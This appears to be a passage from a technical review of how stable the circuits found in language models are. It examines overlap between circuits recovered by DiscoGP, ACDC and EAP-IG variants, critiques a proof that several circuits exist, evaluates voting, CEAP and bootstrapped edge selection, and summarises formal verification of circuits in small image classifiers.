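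Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't list all its circuits, but its last three layers of connections had 3,209 valid ones. Each of these forms a valid circuit for the whole network when combined with the intact earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that discovery algorithms sample from a class of equivalent circuits in language models too. The tiny networks show that such a class can be large, but not how much its members differ in a transformer.

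### Penalising overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues looked for very different circuits with DiscoGP, which learns a keep-or-remove mask for every edge. They use the word "sheaf" for a circuit that can do the task with all other edges set to zero. DiscoGP's loss rewards accuracy on the task (fidelity), a small circuit (sparsity) and failure of the remaining network once the circuit is gone (completeness). To this they added a penalty for reusing edges:

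L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap,

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ_{e∈R} σ(l_e).

Here R is the set of edges in a previously found circuit, l_e is the learned parameter for edge e, and σ(l_e) approximates the probability that the mask keeps that edge. The λ values set the weight of each term. The sparsity term has the same form but covers all edges, so keeping an edge outside R has a weight of λ_s, while keeping one in R has a weight of λ_s + λ_o.

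If heads A and B do the same job and the first circuit uses A, the penalty favors B for the second. If only A can do the job, dropping it would raise the fidelity loss, so the method keeps A unless the penalty is very strong. An edge that two circuits share despite the penalty is therefore more likely to be important than one shared by circuits found without it.

On IOI, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both scored 100% but shared only 96 edges. Their Jaccard index is 96/2,351, or 0.041. That is more than twice the 0.019 expected from random circuits of these sizes, which would share about 46 edges, though Chen, Jin and colleagues describe it as close to chance. The table shows the same comparison for other tasks. In the grammar tests, the model chooses, for example, between "herself" and "himself" to continue "Margaret is describing". The chance values for tasks other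 than IOI are estimates based on the average circuit size in a later experiment.

| Task | Accuracy of the two circuits | Jaccard index | Index by chance | Index without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100%, 100% | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.185 |
| Mixed grammar tests | 96.8%, 92.6% | 0.051 | 0.012 | 0.264 |
| "Herself" or "himself" | 96.0%, 95.3% | 0.062 | 0.012 | 0.210 |
| "Herself" or "themselves" | 98.0%, 91.3% | 0.053 | 0.010 | 0.211 |
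| "These eyes" or "these eye" | 100%, 96.2% | 0.058 | 0.007 | 0.228 |
| Python documentation | 98.9%, 100% | 0.110 | 0.016 | 0.213 |

The penalty reduced the overlap by a factor of two to five, and accuracy fell by at most about seven percentage points. The remaining overlap is two to eight times what would be expected by chance. In the two IOI circuits, most shared edges are in the early layers, and very few are in the middle and late layers.

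The circuits share a larger fraction of their nodes than of their edges. On IOI, their node overlap is 64%, and across all tasks it ranges from 49% to 93%. This is weak evidence that they use the same nodes for the same purpose. The two IOI circuits include 68% and 73% of all nodes, so random selections of those sizes would already overlap by 54%. The penalty also applied only to edges, so it did not discourage reusing nodes.

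### Does a theorem guarantee several circuits?

Chen, Jin and colleagues also offer a proof that different circuits for one task exist under mild assumptions. They assume that each edge e contributes a fixed vector s_e to the model's logits, and that a circuit's effect is the sum of these contributions:

S(C) = Σ_{e∈C} s_e.

The vector has one entry for each logit on each prompt, so its length is D = prompts × logits. The argument then has five steps:

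1. No edge changes any logit by more than B, so for a circuit of s edges, every entry of S(C) lies between −sB and sB.
2. Dividing the range of each entry into steps of width δ produces at most K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D cells.
3. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits fall into the same cell, by the pigeonhole principle. Their logits then differ by at most δ.
4. If a cell contains enough circuits, they can't all overlap heavily, so two of them must have a low Jaccard index.
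5. If a circuit's logits differ from the full model's by less than half the lead of the model's top token over the next, the circuit predicts the same token.

Step 5 requires each circuit to be close to the full model, but steps 3 and 4 show only that the two circuits are close to each other. For example, two circuits that both leave out everything the task needs may produce almost the same logits, but both would fail at the task.

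The proof contains the missing part only as an unsupported claim. In its equations, a circuit's logits differ from the full model's by S(C) plus a small approximation error. S(C) can be as large as sB, but the proof replaces it with δ, which bounds only the difference between the two circuits. An earlier assumption that every pruned circuit stays close to the full model would fill the gap, but it would also make every circuit faithful, including one with no edges.

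The equations also count the effects of the kept edges twice, because they add them to the full model's logits, which already include them. Starting from a network with no edges would fix this without affecting the first four steps, but it would not show that either circuit is faithful.

The counting also has a problem, because the number of cells grows exponentially with D. Chen, Jin and colleagues say the growth is only polynomial, but D is the exponent in the formula for K. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, which form about 10²¹⁶⁹ circuits of 1,158 edges and 2³²⁴⁹¹ circuits of all sizes. The model produces about 50,000 logits for each prediction, so with only two steps per logit, a single prompt gives about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ cells, more than the number of possible circuits.

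The condition is easier to meet if only the logits of the two names count. Suppose that no edge changes either logit by more than 0.1 and that δ is 1. Each entry then has 233 steps, and step 3 works for up to 458 prompts. Step 4 is much stricter, because it requires

(number of circuits) / K > 1 + V,

where V is the number of circuits that overlap a given circuit by more than the chosen limit. This means that K must be less than about 1/P, where P is the probability that two random circuits exceed the limit. For a limit of 0.041, P is about 7 × 10⁻¹³, so K can be at most about 1.4 × 10¹². Two prompts give 233⁴, or about 3 × 10⁹ cells, which is few enough. Three prompts give 233⁶, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁴, which is too many.

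The proof counts only one edge for each head and MLP block, 156 in GPT-2 small, which leaves far fewer circuits to fill the cells. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so different faithful circuits may exist even when it fails. The theorem gives a reason to expect them, since many combinations of edges may have similar total effects, but the evidence that they exist comes from the experiments.

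### What twenty circuits have in common

Different circuits could still share a small core that the task always needs. Chen, Jin and colleagues looked for this core by running DiscoGP twenty times on each task, with and without the overlap penalty.

| Task | Edges in all 20 circuits, without penalty | Edges in all 20 circuits, with penalty | Average edges per circuit, with penalty | Average accuracy, with penalty |
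|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 20 | 11 | 929 | 99.6% |
| Mixed grammar tests | 50 | 37 | 759 | 96.1% |
| "Herself" or "himself" | 21 | 15 | 765 | 94.4% |
| "Herself" or "themselves" | 26 | 10 | 621 | 95.0% |
| "These eyes" or "these eye" | 17 | 17 | 431 | 95.1% |
| Python documentation | 39 | 18 | 1,000 | 99.0% |

In Pythia-160m, 4 to 87 edges, depending on the task, appeared in all twenty circuits found with the penalty, though the circuits in this model were less accurate. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the runs don't converge on a common core.

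Their run-by-run figures suggest otherwise. On IOI with the penalty, the first two circuits shared 213 edges, the first ten shared 25 and the first sixteen shared 11. The last four runs removed none of the 11. If each of these edges had only a 90% chance of appearing in a run, all 11 would have about a 1% chance of surviving four more runs. On the "herself" or "himself" task, the first fourteen circuits shared 15 edges, and the last six runs removed none of them. Twenty random circuits would share no edges.

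The common edges also work without the rest of the circuit. On IOI, the 11-edge intersection scored over 90% with everything else set to zero. Chen, Jin and colleagues then searched these edges for the smallest circuit that still did the task and found one with three edges. They form a single chain:

input → first MLP block → value input of head 7 in layer 10 → output.

This chain alone scored 86.7%, and the rest of the network without it scored 31.3%, where guessing would score 50%.

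### Is the three-edge circuit indispensable?

When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed any one of the three edges from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to between 31.3% and 31.6%. They conclude that no single edge is indispensable. This is true of the full model, which has other routes to the answer, but not of the three-edge circuit. That circuit is a single chain, so cutting any edge stops information about the prompt from reaching the output.

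The result is also hard to explain if the edges matter only as a chain, because cutting one should then do as much damage as cutting two. They may have other roles in the full model. The 31% score is well below chance, so the remaining network must still carry information about the names but favour the wrong one.

The three edges together are harder to replace. Removing them from the twenty IOI circuits reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, and when they were excluded from DiscoGP's search from the start, it found no circuit that scored above 80%. But when Chen, Jin and colleagues split the prompts by the order of the names, DiscoGP found accurate circuits for each order without the three edges, using less than 3.5% of the graph. They infer that the three edges seem indispensable only because IOI combines two tasks.

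A simpler explanation is that a circuit for one order can learn to copy the name in a fixed position without detecting which name is repeated. The right name always comes first in one order and second in the other. Only the mixed prompts require a circuit to detect the repeated name, so success on the separate orders doesn't show that a circuit can do IOI without the core. Testing each circuit on the other order would show whether it relies on position. The full model may also treat the two orders differently, as Franco and colleagues found, but neither order alone tests the whole task.

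### Why the Pythia core looks different

The Pythia experiments seem to show the opposite of the GPT-2 result, where the edges common to all twenty IOI circuits scored over 90% by themselves. The universal core of Pythia-1.4b scored only 12.4% at copying, and only the larger majority core worked nearly as well as the full circuits.

Much of the contrast may come from how the studies measured accuracy. An IOI circuit is correct if it gives the right name a higher probability than one other name, while a copying circuit has to rank the right token above every other token in the vocabulary. A small core could therefore pass the IOI test but fail the copying test.

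Another difference is that Bayat Makou and colleagues used resample ablation for these scores, while Chen, Jin and colleagues used zero ablation. By itself, zero ablation should make it harder for a small core to work, so it can't explain why the GPT-2 core did better.

DiscoGP's objective may have helped to create the core. Its completeness term rewards a circuit if the rest of the network fails without it. Removing any two of the three core edges breaks the model, so including them is an easy way to satisfy this term in every run. The overlap penalty favors circuits that differ in their other edges. ACDC has neither a completeness term nor an overlap penalty.

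A strict intersection of twenty runs can also leave out edges that most runs select. The twenty penalised IOI circuits together contain 7,382 different edges, and the average edge appears in only two or three circuits. But twenty random circuits of the same size would contain about 14,300, so DiscoGP repeatedly selects from a limited part of the graph. A majority core from these circuits, tested with both ablations and both accuracy measures, would be much easier to compare with the one from Pythia.

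### Finding a circuit or making one

The largest differences between circuits come from a method that optimises for accuracy. Such a method may find edges that can do the task in isolation, whether or not the full model uses them that way. There are 2³²⁴⁹¹ possible subsets of edges, and some could give the right answers through a shortcut.

The three-edge circuit may be an example. Wang and colleagues identified head 7 in layer 10 as one of the heads that lower the score of the names they attend to. In the three-edge circuit, this head has a value input but no query or key input, so it must attend equally to every token. The wrong name appears twice in an IOI prompt and the right name once. If the head still lowers the score of each name it reads, it lowers the wrong name's score about twice as much, leaving the right name with the higher score. The circuit would then find the right answer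 by counting names, using a head that normally lowers that answer's score. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would account for the circuit's success with either name order.

The two IOI circuits with little overlap raise a similar doubt. Chen, Jin and colleagues say that such circuits are active during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. But when they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. If the second circuit worked independently inside the model, it should have kept doing the task. Either both circuits need some of the 96 shared edges, or other parts of the network interfere with the second circuit unless those parts are set to zero.

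Méloux and colleagues describe an earlier dispute over the same problem. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions can activate dormant pathways and so give a misleading explanation of how a model works. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such an explanation is still useful if it lets researchers predict and control the model's behaviour. By that standard, two circuits that share almost no edges could both be useful. But a circuit that works only when the rest of the network is set to zero is weak evidence of how the intact model will behave.

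Optimising for accuracy can't explain all the variation, because ACDC and Edge Pruning with a KL loss both compare the circuit's whole output with the full model's and still return different circuits. However, the circuits that overlap by only 4% are better evidence of what a search can find in GPT-2 than of how many separate mechanisms the model uses.

One way to tell the two apart would be to compare each component's activity in the circuit with its activity in the full model on the same prompts. If head 7 in layer 10 attends mainly to the names in the full model but to every token equally in the circuit, the circuit uses the head differently. Another test would be to train the masks on a copy of GPT-2 with randomly shuffled weights. If this also produced accurate IOI circuits, high accuracy would not show that a circuit reflects what the model learned.

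## What makes recovered circuits more stable?

A circuit can change from one run to the next because the method measured some effects imprecisely, or because several edges do the same job and the method must pick one. Better measurement helps only with the first problem. Some remedies make every run pick the same edge, which raises agreement between runs but doesn't show that only that edge would work.

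### Three draws and a vote

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit from each of at least three independent prompt samples and keeping only the edges that appear in two or more of the circuits. In a made-up example, heads A and B do the same job, so each run keeps only one of their edges.

| Edge | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge 1 | kept | kept | kept | keep |
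| Edge 2 | kept | kept | kept | keep |
| Edge 3 | kept | – | kept | keep |
| Edge 4 | – | kept | – | drop |
| A's edge | kept | – | kept | keep |
| B's edge | – | kept | – | drop |

If a single run selects an edge with probability r, a majority vote over three independent runs keeps it with probability 3r² − 2r³. This is 97% for r = 0.9 and 3% for r = 0.1. Suppose a graph has 100 edges that each run selects 90% of the time and 1,000 that it selects 10% of the time. Circuits from single runs then have 190 edges on average, and two of them have a Jaccard index of about 0.31. Circuits from the vote have 125 edges on average, and two of them have an index of about 0.61.

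One run on three times as many prompts takes about as much compute as three separate runs, and may work slightly better than a majority vote over them when sampling noise is the only problem. Suppose an edge's true effect exceeds the threshold by half of a single run's standard error. A single run keeps the edge 69% of the time, a majority vote over three runs keeps it 77% of the time, and one run on the pooled prompts keeps it 81% of the time. But three separate runs also show how often each edge appears, which one pooled run can't.

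### The reported gain of five points

Bayat Makou and colleagues report that combining draws raised accuracy by about five percentage points. In the main text, they attribute the gain to a majority vote, but in a later summary table they attribute it to union circuits, which contain every edge found in any draw. They report in both places that transfer efficiency changed by at most 0.012, so the two descriptions probably refer to the same experiment.

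The union is the more likely source of the five-point gain because it is much larger. The paper reports that up to 46% of edges appeared in only one draw. If that figure belongs to Pythia-1.4b, where about a quarter of edges appeared in all three, the union would have about 3,800 edges and the voted circuit about 2,100. The average single circuit has about 2,280. The union's extra edges could easily explain the gain, whereas the voted circuit would have to outperform single circuits slightly larger than itself.

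The majority core from the frequency experiment is better evidence for voting, although that vote was across conditions instead of draws. The core kept nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy, so voting doesn't necessarily break a circuit. Three draws per frequency band are too few to test whether voting makes circuits repeatable, because they give only one vote per band, and comparing two independent votes would take at least six draws.

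### What a vote does to substitutes

Suppose each run keeps either A's edge or B's edge, with equal probability. Across three runs, one edge must appear at least twice, so a two-of-three vote keeps exactly one. Two independent votes still disagree half the time, just as two single runs do. A strict vote, which requires an edge to appear in all three runs, drops both edges 75% of the time, and the resulting circuit may fail even though every run found a working one.

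Like the majority core, a majority vote can drop every substitute. With four draws, A and B tie 37.5% of the time, and then neither has a majority. With three substitutes and three draws, there is a 22% chance that each draw keeps a different one. A voted circuit therefore needs its own accuracy test, even if every circuit that went into it worked.

When the method slightly prefers one substitute over another, a vote over many runs will almost always pick the preferred one. If single runs keep A 60% of the time and B 40%, A wins a vote over three runs 65% of the time and a vote over 101 runs 98% of the time. Circuits chosen by the larger vote would almost always agree on A, even though B worked in 40% of single runs.

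### How many draws, and at what cost

Bayat Makou and colleagues calculated that they needed two to five draws, depending on the model, to detect the small differences in overlap between frequency bands. Three draws gave at least an 89% chance of detection in four of their five models. Extra draws help quickly because the number of pairs to compare grows faster than the number of draws. Three circuits from one band form three pairs, and five form ten. The gain is smaller than the increase in pairs would imply, because pairs that share a circuit aren't independent.

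An edge that appears in 70% of runs wins a majority vote 78% of the time with three draws and 84% with five, so a five-draw vote still misses about 16% of such edges. This calculation doesn't establish how many draws a vote needs.

Choosing thresholds took about 289 of the 736 GPU-hours for the copying circuits, and discovery took about 447. Each model needs only one threshold search, so going from three draws to five would add only discovery time, about 300 hours at the current average of six hours per circuit. That average is higher than the longest single run, which took 3.5 hours, so the discovery total probably includes other work.

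### CEAP: following the signal along the path

Wu and colleagues tried to reduce resampling variance by scoring edges more accurately. Their method, CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), is a modification of EAP-IG. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K small steps. If a_k is what an edge carries at step k, and g_k is the gradient of the output metric with respect to it, the two scores are

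EAP-IG: (a_K − a_0) · (1/K) Σ g_k,

CEAP: Σ g_k · (a_{k+1} − a_k),

with k running from 0 to K − 1. EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, as if the edge's signal changed at a constant rate. CEAP weights each gradient by how much the signal changes during that step. When an edge carries a vector, both methods add up the scores of its entries.

In an example from the paper, the difference reverses the ranking of two edges. The output is the sum of their contributions, and the input moves in three equal stages. The first edge's signal rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, while its gradient is 1, then 0, then 1. Its real contribution is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is also its CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 10/9. The second edge's signal rises by 1 in each stage with a gradient of 1/3, so it contributes 1 and scores 1 under both methods.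 EAP-IG therefore ranks the first edge higher, although removing the second would change the output more. Wu and colleagues give EAP-IG's scores as 10/3 and 3 because they leave out a factor of 1/3, which doesn't affect the order.

They prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each edge. In that case, adding up gradient times change along the path gives the exact change in an edge's function, which equals the change in output from patching that edge alone.

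The proof doesn't cover substitutes, such as a and b in the earlier network, whose output min(1, a + b) is not a sum of separate functions. Both signals rise at a constant rate, so CEAP gives each edge 0.5, as EAP-IG does, and therefore also divides credit among duplicates. The proof also doesn't imply that circuits will vary less, so the evidence for greater stability has to come from experiments. EAP-IG's error in the example above would be identical on every run, which means the method could be consistently wrong.

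### How much CEAP helps

Wu and colleagues compared the two methods in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160m and Pythia-2.8b on the IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement tasks. From about 10,000 prompts per task, they drew four samples of 1,000, used each to extract a circuit, and calculated the Jaccard index for all six pairs of circuits. They repeated this for a range of circuit sizes and kept the templates separate, so differences between templates could not affect the result.

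CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much, depending on the model, template and circuit size. Wu and colleagues plot these results as curves but don't report an average gain. They claim in their abstract that CEAP can "substantially lessen" resampling variance, but it doesn't do so reliably, since it sometimes only matches EAP-IG.

CEAP had no consistent advantage in faithfulness. In GPT-2 XL, it reached low unfaithfulness with smaller circuits on nearly all the agreement templates, but the results for IOI and greater-than were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because both methods score edges while every edge moves from its corrupted to its clean value, whereas the finished circuit holds the excluded edges at their corrupted values. The network's states when the circuit runs therefore differ from those in which the edges were scored.

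CEAP takes about as much compute as EAP-IG for the same number of steps. These experiments used 200 steps, while Hanna and colleagues used five for EAP-IG, so the results don't show how much CEAP would help with the usual amount of compute.

### Steadier scores for the same circuit

For prompts where the full model's effect is close to zero, Wu and colleagues also recommend two ways to make unfaithfulness less erratic without changing the circuit.

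One measure is pessimistic unfaithfulness, the worst unfaithfulness of any circuit with at least a given number of edges. It can't rise as the number of edges grows, which makes trends easier to see. But it assigns a larger circuit's bad score to smaller ones. On the agreement prompt where a circuit of 31 edges scored 0.27 and a larger one scored about 80, the pessimistic value at 31 edges is at least about 80.

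The other is to add up effects over all prompts before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did when they scored the IOI circuit:

U = |1 − Σ Q_C / Σ Q_M|,

where Q_C and Q_M are the effects for the circuit and the full model on each prompt. In the earlier example of two prompts with unfaithfulness of 0.09 and 14, the average is about 7. Adding the effects first gives |1 − (4.0 + 0.30)/(4.4 + 0.02)| = 0.03.

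The low value is partly misleading because the circuit falls short by 0.40 on one prompt and overshoots by 0.28 on the other, and these errors mostly cancel. Adding the sizes of the errors instead prevents this and gives 0.68/4.42 = 0.15, while still giving little weight to prompts with weak effects.

### Bootstrapped edge selection

The BlackboxNLP workshop held a competition in 2025 to improve circuit discovery on the MIB benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) lists eight methods from three teams. One team, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, looked for edges whose EAP-IG scores depend on the sample (*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, 2025). For GPT-2 small on IOI, 9.1% of edges scored positive in some of the ten samples and negative in others, so it was unclear whether they helped or hurt the right answer.

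To filter out such edges, they redrew the dataset τ = 10 times with replacement and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each edge's ten scores. They kept an edge only if the interval

μ ± 1.96 · σ/√τ

lay entirely beyond a fixed cutoff.

This filter is weaker than it looks because its interval is about three times too narrow to show how much a score would vary with a new sample. The standard deviation across redrawn datasets already estimates that variation, but the filter divides it by √τ, so more redraws would narrow the interval further without adding any data. For example, an edge with μ = 1 and σ = 1 has an interval from 0.38 to 1.62, so it passes a cutoff of zero. If its scores follow a normal distribution, about one sample in six would give it a negative score.

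The team measured circuit quality in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and perfect faithfulness, and lower is better. The table compares the usual selection with bootstrapping on the validation sets. MCQA and ARC are sets of multiple-choice questions, and Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion) are language models.

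| Model and task | CPR, usual | CPR, bootstrapped | CMD, usual | CMD, bootstrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5, MCQA | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2, MCQA | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2, ARC | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

Bootstrapping improved CPR in all six cases but worsened CMD in four. It therefore helped find edges that raise the score of the right answer, but often made the circuit less like the full model. Nikankin and colleagues didn't test whether two bootstrapped circuits overlap more than two circuits found without bootstrapping.

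Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether greedy selection limits EAP-IG's performance. They used integer linear programming to find the connected set of edges with the highest total score, instead of adding one edge at a time. In early experiments, the resulting circuits had much higher total scores but were little more faithful, which they attribute to inaccurate scores. For attribution methods, then, improving the scores seems to matter more than improving the selection step. The result doesn't apply to ACDC, which measures the effect of each removal as it goes.

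### Ensembles of methods

A different entry with the same main title, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), combined several discovery methods in three ways. A parallel ensemble merges the scores from EAP and two versions of EAP-IG. A sequential ensemble starts Edge Pruning from a fast method's scores. A hybrid takes the plain average of all four sets of scores. The hybrid had the best CPR and CMD on both the public and private leaderboards.

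These results are also about faithfulness, and the effect on repeatability is uncertain. Averaging four scores halves the noise if their errors are independent. But the three attribution methods use the same prompts, so an unusual sample probably shifts their scores in similar ways. With a correlation of 0.8 between errors, averaging four scores reduces the noise by only 8%.

The sequential ensemble could raise agreement for a different reason. If every run starts from the same attribution scores and A scores slightly higher than B, training will tend to keep A whatever the random seed. Fixing the seed, or always testing heads in the same order, has a similar effect. These choices make an analysis easier to reproduce, but they don't make B any less effective.

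### Asking a narrower question

Some variation disappears when researchers stop averaging over prompts that the model treats differently. Different prompt templates can activate different circuits, so researchers can extract a separate circuit for each template.

This would have mattered in Wu and colleagues' example of a plural-verb circuit that made the model favour singular verbs. The two circuits in that test came from the prompts "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". They had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form a probability 0.120 higher than the wrong one. This lead fell to 0.072 with the prompt's own circuit, and with the first prompt's circuit the wrong form was more probable by 0.224. Swapping circuits had much less effect on the first prompt, where the right form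 led by 0.336 with the prompt's own circuit and by 0.257 with the other.

Extracting a separate circuit for each of the agreement dataset's 30 templates, counting singular and plural versions as different templates, would require 150 extractions at five draws per template. Grouping similar templates first would reduce that number, and in GPT-2 small the agreement templates formed only two clear groups. Wu and colleagues suggest going further and defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. A task's circuit would then be consistent across its prompts by definition, but testing it on new templates could still refute the claim of consistency.

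Another way to narrow the question is to consider individual token positions. The method in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* keeps or removes each edge separately at each position, so it can show whether a model uses the same edge at different positions for different prompts, which ordinary circuits can't. This description is more precise but not necessarily more stable, because each edge becomes many smaller ones, and more of these may have effects close to the threshold.

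Specifying the output more fully can also narrow the range of possible circuits, as the comparison between KL divergence and a task loss suggested. However, Wu and colleagues found that KL divergence sometimes became infinite in Pythia-160m because rounding turned very small probabilities into exact zeros.

### Features and distributions

Researchers can also build circuits from learned features instead of whole heads and MLP blocks. These features can come from sparse autoencoders or from transcoders, which approximate an MLP block with a larger set of simpler units. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that using features may resolve ambiguities in components with several roles, but they leave open whether feature circuits are closer to unique. Finer units could also create new substitutes if several similar features carry the same signal.

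They also propose Bayesian circuit discovery, which would assign probabilities to different circuits, and expect methods that combine many circuits to be more robust than those that return only one. Repeated runs provide a rough version of the Bayesian approach, especially if researchers record which edges appear together. Suppose A's edge and B's edge each appear in ten of twenty runs. They should appear together in about five runs if they vary independently, and in none if they are substitutes.

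Some pairs will fit this pattern by chance. Two independent edges that each appear half the time have a 0.3% chance of never appearing together in twenty runs, and 1,000 such edges form about 500,000 pairs. To test a promising pair, the researcher takes a circuit that contains A's edge, replaces it with B's edge and whatever B needs upstream, and measures accuracy. If accuracy holds after the swap but drops when the circuit has neither edge, A and B are substitutes. This test requires only a few evaluations per pair, and it reveals alternatives that a vote or a fixed seed would hide.

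### A reporting protocol

Méloux and colleagues call for researchers to resample their data and report stability as a matter of routine. Software that runs several methods in one framework would make this easier. *CircuitKIT* (2026), for example, offers thirteen discovery algorithms with shared diagnostics and matched baselines. The evidence supports the following steps:

1. *State every choice that can change the circuit.* These include the graph, ablation, metric, threshold, testing order, seed and number of prompts. The last should be the number that the software used, since one batch may be far smaller than the dataset.
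2. *Extract at least three circuits from fresh prompts, and five for models with a billion parameters or more.* Keep templates separate until a test shows that they share a circuit.
3. *Publish how often each edge appeared.* A voted circuit alone doesn't show which edges narrowly lost.
4. *Report circuit sizes and the overlap expected by chance with every Jaccard index.* Compare overlap between conditions with overlap between draws of the same condition.
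5. *Test the single circuits and the voted circuit on held-out prompts, keeping only the selected edges.* Test them on the other conditions too before claiming that the mechanisms differ.
6. *Try exchanging edges that vary between runs.* If an exchange works, list both versions.
7. *Analyse each model separately.* In the Pythia copying experiments, the share of universal edges and relative circuit size had a correlation of 0.96 across all models, but an average of 0.01 within each model.

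## Can the stability of a circuit be proved?

Every test described so far, including the statistical ones, checks a circuit on a finite set of prompts and can miss failures on others. For small networks, researchers can rule out such failures with a verifier, a program that proves statements about every input in a region. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, built a verifier into greedy pruning, so each removal requires a proof instead of a measurement. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, ask how many examples in the dataset can change before the method selects different components.

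### What the verifier has to prove

A verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the output. It tries to prove that the condition holds for every allowed input, or to find one that violates it. If it runs out of time, the answer is unknown.

Verification can find disagreements that sampling misses. For example, suppose a network outputs x + ReLU(x − 1) and a circuit keeps only the first term. The two agree on the inputs 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, so a test on those three inputs would find no difference. A verifier that covers all inputs up to 1.2 would find that they differ by as much as 0.2.

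Hadad and colleagues define two guarantees for a circuit C within a full network G. On input z, the network outputs f_G(z), and the circuit outputs f_C(z | α) when everything outside it carries the values α. The tolerance δ is the largest difference they accept between these two outputs.

- *Input robustness:* |f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in a region Z. The values α stay fixed, for example at zero.
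- *Patching robustness:* |f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for every α that the full network can produce on inputs in Z. Here the input x stays fixed.

The region Z contains every image that differs from a sample image by at most ε in each pixel value.

Both conditions compare two networks, but a verifier can only take one network as input. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the full network and the circuit into a single "Siamese" network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, the full network receives an input z that can vary over the region, while the circuit receives x. Extra connections copy the values of the removed components from the full network into the circuit.

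### Tests on four image networks

They tested the method on networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), and on one that predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from runway images (TaxiNet). The components were single neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters in the others. A convolutional filter detects a local pattern across the image.

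Pruning ran from the last layer to the first and removed a component if the circuit without it still met the condition. This rule limits the total error, while ACDC's limits the rise in error from each removal. The sampling version checked the condition on three images, and the provable version used the verifier to check it over the whole region around them. The table gives averages over at least 100 circuits for each network, with zero ablation.

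| Network | Components | Circuit size, sampling | Circuit size, provable | Sampling circuits that were robust | Time, sampling (s) | Time, provable (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 | 612 |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 | 991 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 | 2,971 |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 | 180 |

All the provable circuits are robust by construction, and they need only one to three more components on average. However, running time rises by a factor of about 2,000 to 18,000.

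The sampling version is a weak baseline, however, because it never tests changed images. Greedy pruning also tends to leave a circuit's error close to the tolerance δ. If δ is 2 and the error on the sample images is 1.99, a tiny change to an image can push the error over the limit. Checking some changed images as well, or pruning with a stricter tolerance, might remove much of the gap with little extra computation, though neither would guarantee stability.

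A circuit that fails the condition may still give the right answer. In the three classification networks, the condition limits how much the logit of the correct class may change. When Hadad and colleagues required only that the correct class keep half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampling circuits for MNIST were robust.

### Larger regions need larger circuits

Provably robust circuits must include more of the network as the region grows. For MNIST, raising ε from 0.005 to 0.05 reduced the share of sampling circuits that were robust from 46% to zero, while the provable circuits grew from 14.5 neurons to 28.8, nearly the whole network. For TaxiNet, the provable circuits already contained 7.9 of the 8 filters at ε = 0.01, so they explain very little despite being robust.

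A looser tolerance δ makes the provable circuits smaller. On MNIST, they shrank from 22.0 neurons at δ = 0.5 to 12.3 at δ = 3. The sampling circuits became more robust on MNIST, from 15.6% to 34.0%, but less robust on TaxiNet, from 32.1% at δ = 0.5 to 6.1% at δ = 1.2. A likely reason is that pruning removes more of the network when the tolerance is looser, which can use up the added tolerance.

Language models are currently far beyond this method. The MNIST circuits took about 20 seconds per neuron. At the same time per edge, one pass over the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small would take about seven and a half days, and each proof would be much harder in a network of that size. Hadad and colleagues say that transformers remain a major challenge for verifiers. Text also has no obvious region of inputs to verify. Small changes to the vectors that represent a prompt's tokens mostly produce vectors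 that match no token, and a reworded prompt may lie far outside the region those small changes cover.

### Ablated values from nearly the same image

For patching robustness, Hadad and colleagues compared the provable method with pruning under zero and mean ablation.

| Network | Size, zero | Robust, zero | Size, mean | Robust, mean | Size, provable | Time, provable (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
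| MNIST | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 |
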